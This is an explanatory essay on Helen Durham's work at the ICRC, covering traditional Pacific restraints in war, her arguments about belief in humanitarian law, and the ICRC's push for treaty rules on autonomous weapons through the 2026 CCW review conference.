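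These examples make it hard to argue that the basic idea of restraint came from Europe, but they do not show that Pacific societies had an equivalent of the Geneva Conventions. The booklet also reports cannibalism, the rape of captives and raids in which nobody distinguished fighters from civilians. Some Tongan chiefs avoided the penalty for burning sacred temples by hiring Fijians to do it.

The reasons for restraint often differed too. In the Papua New Guinea Highlands, clans limited the violence when they fought relatives but showed strangers much less mercy. Whether a warrior could kill a woman depended partly on how much revenge her death would bring. Modern IHL protects a civilian whoever her relatives are, even if nobody can avenge her. This large difference is easy to miss in a list of similar-looking rules.

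The most striking document in the booklet is a set of rules that Māori leaders sent the British in 1864, before the battle of Gate Pā in New Zealand. The rules promised to spare the wounded, unarmed Europeans, women and children. The first Geneva Convention dates from the same year. But the document is a doubtful example of ancient custom, because Henare Taratoa, who wrote it, had been to a mission school, and one rule offered safety to any soldier who fled to a priest's house. Christian teaching may explain the rules as well as Māori tradition does.

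The method also can't show how common restraint was. The researchers chose examples to illustrate humanitarian principles, although they reported contrary practices too. Much of the evidence came from stories that had changed as people retold them, and the booklet sometimes attributes one clan's custom to a whole country. Its editors acknowledge all this and warn readers not to overstate the parallels.

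Durham intended the project to persuade. A government may listen more readily to a lawyer who starts with the namele than to one who starts with a Swiss businessman in 1859. In his review, *Insights into traditional Pacific warfare 'rules'*, the journalism academic Robie (2010) called the booklet important but also wanted a book that applied IHL to recent conflicts in Bougainville and the Solomon Islands. Nobody appears to have tested whether soldiers who learn about the old customs behave any better.

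### Belief in the law

Durham opened a June 2019 keynote speech, advertised in the Geneva Academy's *Black Magic, Zombies and Dragons* (2019), with another Pacific story. She had once tried to persuade Papua New Guinea's health minister, who was also a tribal chief, to protect the red cross emblem by law. He compared the emblem to black magic, which protects those who believe in it and protect it in return. In the published essay, *Black Magic*, on the ICRC's blog, she applies this idea to IHL as a whole and, in the last part, discusses new weapons.

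Durham argues that lawyers and aid workers have helped to weaken the law by talking about it mainly when somebody breaks it. A public that hears only about bombed hospitals may reasonably conclude that the rules are worthless. Governments then have less reason to defend them, and soldiers have less reason to obey them. She wants people to report compliance as well as violations.

Durham supports this with two pieces of ICRC work. "IHL in Action" is a database of cases from around the world in which somebody followed the law. "Roots of Restraint" is a study of what shapes the behaviour of soldiers and fighters. She cites its finding that training strengthens respect for the law, and its attention to the informal norms people absorb from their own group.

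The database can be used to refute the claim that IHL never works, but not to show how often the law is obeyed, because the ICRC looked for cases of compliance and did not count all the occasions on which a commander could have complied or refused. A thousand cases of compliance would be half of two thousand such occasions, but only 0.1% of a million. A case of compliance also does not prove that the law caused it, since a commander may spare a hospital because bombing it would waste ammunition and anger an ally.

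"Roots of Restraint" is more useful to her argument. If fighters copy the norms of their group, a belief that everyone breaks the rules could well make them more willing to break them too. But this doesn't show that news coverage of atrocities has that effect, and the essay offers no direct evidence that it does. Publicity can also strengthen a rule. When a government denies bombing a hospital or makes excuses for it, it accepts that hospitals are protected. Durham began her own career by collecting accounts of rape so that judges would enforce a rule they had neglected.

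Six years later she was still proud of the collection of examples. She told Devpolicy Talks that armies had saved lives by changing the calibre of a weapon or choosing targets differently, and that the real problem was governments' willingness to apply the law. The examples fit that view, but they cannot show how much of the failure comes from a lack of political will and how much from weaknesses in the law.

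The zombies in her title are people whom governments call terrorists. Durham argues that some leaders describe them as less than human and then treat them as if they had no legal protection. She includes the families of foreign fighters, among them orphaned children whose own countries do not want them back. She is plainly right on the law. Calling a group terrorist does not change whether IHL applies to a conflict, and IHL protects a captured or wounded fighter whatever he has done. A state may still prosecute him for his crimes, but it must give him a fair trial and decent conditions.

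It is harder to show that the language causes the mistreatment. Durham reports that ICRC staff had seen detainees in inhumane conditions and prosecutions without basic safeguards, but she names no country or case, as one would expect given the ICRC's confidentiality. Fear of further attacks could cause both the harsh language and the harsh treatment. She accepts that governments have legitimate security concerns.

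Her argument is stronger on counter-terrorism laws, because their effect does not depend on anyone's attitude. A broad ban on supporting terrorists can make it a crime to train an armed group in IHL, or can stop aid workers from crossing a front line to recover bodies. Durham welcomed a Security Council resolution of March 2019 that urged states to consider how measures against terrorist financing affect humanitarian work. In December 2022, after she had left the ICRC, the Council exempted humanitarian aid from the asset freezes in all its sanctions regimes, though states' own criminal laws can still restrict that aid.

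## How did she come to work on autonomous weapons, and what is her view?

Durham came to work on autonomous weapons through her job at the ICRC, which was already working on the subject. The ICRC first raised its concerns publicly in 2011 and brought experts together to discuss them in March 2014, a few months before she arrived in Geneva. That May, states held their first meeting on the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

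### The forum and the definition

The CCW is a 1980 framework treaty with five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon or danger, such as incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they held three informal meetings on autonomous weapons before agreeing in 2016 to set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. The group began work in 2017.

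In a position paper, the ICRC (2021) defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, after a person launches it or switches it on, strikes when its sensors match something in the surroundings to a "target profile", a general description such as a shape or a radio signal. The definition does not mention AI and depends on whether a person chose the specific target. A missile that a pilot aims at a specific bunker is therefore not autonomous, however advanced its guidance. Some experts describe a landmine as a crude autonomous weapon.

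Armed forces already use weapons of this kind. Some warships have guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, and some tanks have similar protection. Operators who can intervene supervise almost all of these weapons, and most run in autonomous mode only briefly and away from civilians. But many remote-controlled weapons can already find and track targets on their own, and the ICRC warned that a software upgrade, or just a change of doctrine, would allow them to fire on their own too.

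### A weapon that hunts radars

Suppose an air force launches a small drone with a warhead to circle over a district for four hours and dive at any air-defence radar it detects. The commander knows what kind of signal will trigger a strike, where the search area ends and when the fuel will run out, but not which radar the drone will hit, exactly when, or what will be next to it.

Distinction is the easier rule to satisfy here, because a military radar is always a lawful target. The commander still has to be confident that no civilian radar in the district, such as one at an airport, gives off a signal that fits the profile.

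Proportionality is harder to judge, because the commander must weigh the civilian harm she expects against the military advantage. When she launches the drone, the only known radar may be in an empty field. Three hours later, its crew may have parked it beside a school where families are sheltering. A pilot who saw the families could break off the attack, but the drone's sensors detect only the radar signal. The commander could assume the worst about every street in the district, but she would then be making one rough guess about many possible attacks. Her judgement at launch becomes less reliable as the flight gets longer and the area gets larger.

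The problem is worse when the targets are less distinctive than radars. In his May 2021 speech to diplomats, *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, Maurer imagined a sensor that reacted to civilian buses because they were similar in shape to army transports. The weapon might strike buses over a wide area without its user being able to stop it.

### From human control to a treaty

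From 2015, and for most of Durham's time as director, the ICRC asked states to agree on limits on autonomous weapons but left open whether those limits should be law. In an April 2016 paper, it described views on the subject, including its own, as still evolving. Human control was an obvious place to start, because governments could endorse it without first agreeing on a treaty. In March 2019 the ICRC called it the common ground on which states could build, citing the experts' agreement in 2018 that people must keep responsibility for the use of force. That agreement was too general for a commander to work out, for example, how long a radar-hunting drone may stay in the air.

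The ICRC tried to make the idea more precise. In a 2018 report on ethics, it concluded that the loss of human agency, responsibility and dignity might "perhaps" rule out autonomous weapons that target people. A 2019 paper dealt with AI and machine learning, which can make a weapon's reactions very hard to explain. By July 2020 the ICRC had proposed limits covering predictability, types of target, duration and area of use, the presence of civilians, and supervision.

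On 12 May 2021 the ICRC also settled its position on the law, dropping the "perhaps" of 2018 and recommending "new legally binding rules". It said states should prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people.

All other autonomous weapons would stay legal under a combination of restrictions:

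- limits on targets, such as allowing only objects that are military by nature, like missiles, radars and warships;
- limits on how long the weapon operates, over what area and on what scale, so that a person can judge a specific attack;
- limits on the situation, such as allowing use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects;
- requirements for supervision, with an operator who can intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

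A tank is military by nature, whereas a bus becomes a military target only while soldiers are using it. The radar-hunting drone could remain legal under this scheme, but probably not if it operated for four hours over a populated district.

The ICRC gave a legal and an ethical reason for its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The legal reason is that whether a person is a lawful target depends on behaviour and can change in seconds. A soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded is protected, and a civilian may lose protection by joining the fighting. These situations vary too much for any target profile to describe them all. The ethical reason is that a person can decide not to kill even when the law allows it, and a machine process removes that possibility. Apart from landmines, the ICRC knew of no autonomous weapons then in use against people.

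The ICRC did not specify how much understanding of a weapon is "sufficient", and it accepted that states would have to work out exactly what the bans covered. The ethical argument also applies to weapons that the proposed ban would not cover. An autonomous weapon that strikes a tank, for example, will probably kill the crew without anyone having chosen them. The ICRC acknowledged an ethical concern whenever these weapons endanger people, but considered it most acute when people are the target.

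In *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, the British campaign group Article 36 called the ICRC's new position significant, both for its call for law and for the structure of the proposed rules.

### What Durham has said

Durham made her fullest published comments on autonomous weapons in 2019, two years before the treaty call, in the "dragons" part of *Black Magic*, her essay on the ICRC's blog. She had been watching the last episodes of *Game of Thrones*, in which a dragon burns a crowded city. The scene made her think about the power of new weapons and "the degree of human control".

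The illustration is odd because a queen is riding the dragon and chooses to burn the city, so closer human control would not have saved the people who die. The scene is a better argument for distinction than for human control, which is useful only if the person in control is trying to obey the law.

Durham wrote that armed forces should use AI "to augment – not replace – human judgment in armed conflict". She worried that major powers competing for military advantage would deploy it before thinking through the risks. Her three areas of concern were autonomous weapons that use AI, cyber and information warfare, and systems that help commanders make decisions. She called for internationally agreed limits, but not for a treaty, which was the ICRC's position at the time. The blog carries a disclaimer that its posts are not formal ICRC policy, but Durham writes "we" throughout this passage, so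 it is hard to tell her personal view from her employer's.

Her principle covers more than the 2021 proposals. If software recommends a building and an officer approves the strike, a person has chosen the target and the weapon is not autonomous. Yet an officer who approves dozens of recommendations an hour, with no time to check them, has in practice let the software replace his judgement. A treaty based on the ICRC's proposals would leave that problem to existing law.

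In 2025 Durham told Devpolicy Talks that she had "worked with the president of the ICRC" on an appeal to diplomats for a treaty. She said the organisation had spent ten years asking states where in a chain of decisions people should be involved, and called for a treaty when it did not get an answer it was happy with. That period is consistent with the ICRC first voicing concern in 2011, although it had been asking for agreed limits only since 2015. She called the appeal "a start" and thought a treaty might take another ten years.

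In the essay she writes of "human control". She does not use the phrase "meaningful human control", which campaigners made popular, there or in the interview. The ICRC has used the longer phrase since she left, including in the full title of ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from November, but it has not insisted that a treaty include those words. In a March 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC argued that the principle should guide how states write and interpret the rules, even if they do not list human control as a separate requirement. Most of the restrictions would then come from the specific limits.

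### Why new law for weapons but not for hacking?

Durham's essay also discusses cyber operations, where she was more cautious about new law. She argued that IHL already governs cyber attacks in an armed conflict, and that states need to assess whether they also require more specific rules. *Cyber operations during armed conflict*, a 2020 ICRC post on the same blog, argues that it would be absurd if IHL did not apply, because an army could not fire a missile at a hospital but could lawfully destroy the same hospital's computers by hacking them.

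Governments disagree about whether civilian data deserves the same protection as civilian objects, and whether disabling a system without physically damaging it counts as an "attack". The ICRC wanted them to take clear positions on such questions, because the answers would affect whether the existing rules are enough.

In 2020 the ICRC's two policies were closer than they now appear, since it had not yet asked for binding rules on autonomous weapons either. Its reasons for doing so a year later apply only partly to hacking. In many cyber operations somebody chooses which network to attack, and the legal argument is about what words like "attack" cover. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target, so even a perfectly clear definition of an attack would not give her the information she needs. (Malware that spreads by itself is closer to an autonomous weapon, and the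 post treats it as unlawful if it does indiscriminate damage.)

The ethical objection to killing people on the basis of sensor data is also not a rule of existing law, and lawyers cannot make it one just by interpreting the treaties more carefully. The ICRC feared that if action was delayed, armies would get used to longer flights and wider search areas, and that their practice could weaken the protection civilians already have.

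### The case against a treaty

Some governments consider national measures sufficient. They point out that IHL applies to every weapon, including those not yet invented. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol also requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they adopt it. A weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians should fail that review. In 2019 Australia gave the Group of Governmental Experts a paper on its "system of control", which combines such reviews with training, rules of engagement and other checks.

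On this view a treaty is premature, because the technology is still changing and diplomats might ban something useful. Supporters of autonomous weapons expect them to react faster than people, to keep working when an enemy jams the radio link, and to need fewer operators. Some also expect them to be more accurate, or to comply with the law better than frightened and exhausted soldiers.

The ICRC replied that reviewers cannot judge a weapon if they do not understand how it works, which is a serious problem with machine learning. Maurer added that states have often made specific rules for new weapons even though the general law already applied, from exploding bullets in 1868 to blinding lasers more than a century later. Another weakness is that each state conducts its own reviews, so two governments can examine the same drone and reach opposite conclusions, and neither has to publish its reasoning.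 A drone that passes review can also become dangerous if a commander leaves it over a town for too long.

The ICRC was less convincing on accuracy. It rightly objected to comparing machines with people, since people are responsible either way, and proposed comparing people who choose their targets with people who leave the choice to a sensor. It then asserted that autonomous weapons reduce accuracy because their users know less about what they will hit. That claim needs evidence of how often each method kills the wrong people, and the paper offers no figures. The claim may well be true in a city, but a sensor may easily do better against incoming missiles at sea.

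The main disagreement is therefore over the proposed ban on targeting people. Opponents are right that it goes beyond existing law, and the ICRC does not deny this.

### Five years of talks

Durham's call for a treaty had not produced one by the time she left office. The experts failed to adopt a substantive report in 2021, which the account from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) attributes mainly to Russia, but also to India and Cuba. That December, the CCW's members held a review conference, which takes place about every five years, and gave the experts only ten more days of meetings. Their task, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, was to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures".

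Durham left six months later. The experts had a somewhat firmer mandate for 2024 to 2026, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025).

Meanwhile, the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) noted a trend towards armies loosening their own limits on where they use these weapons and against what targets. Human Rights Watch (2026) cited growing reports of the weapons being used on the battlefield.

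By the summer of 2026 the experts had a detailed draft that would ban the use of autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit, and would require human judgement and control. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC accepted the draft as a basis for negotiations but proposed wording to fill two gaps. The draft had no ban on targeting people, and it no longer included a clause restricting the weapons to targets that are military by nature. The ICRC also gave reasons that were not in its 2021 paper, including the risk that police forces would use anti-personnel versions.

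On 25 August António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, Maurer's successor at the ICRC, appealed to states to start negotiating a treaty, warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). The experts' last session began on 31 August. Their chair told a UN meeting that the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September (United Nations, 2026), though Human Rights Watch says the session ended in the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch called the report "significantly watered down", but counted a record number of states in favour of negotiating binding rules.

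The decision then passed to the Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft text was weakened. On Friday the "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions" and "restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to all three words, and they were gone by half past three. The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold, who clearly wanted a treaty, calls this a failure and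 blames both Russia and the United States. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers, including Russia and the United States.

Other reports were more positive. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP story in The New Indian Express, presents the decision as opening the way to an agreement. Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre sur les robots* (2026) reports that 128 states agreed to draw up a framework over two years, but that a binding accord is out of reach for now.

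The wording mostly supports the gloomier reading. It repeats the phrase "elaborate, by consensus" from December 2021, which leaves every government with a veto. But members have now agreed to elaborate "an instrument" instead of "possible measures", which is modest progress for five years. Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to look outside the CCW. A majority could adopt a treaty elsewhere by vote, as it did with the nuclear ban, but Russia and the United States would be free to stay out.
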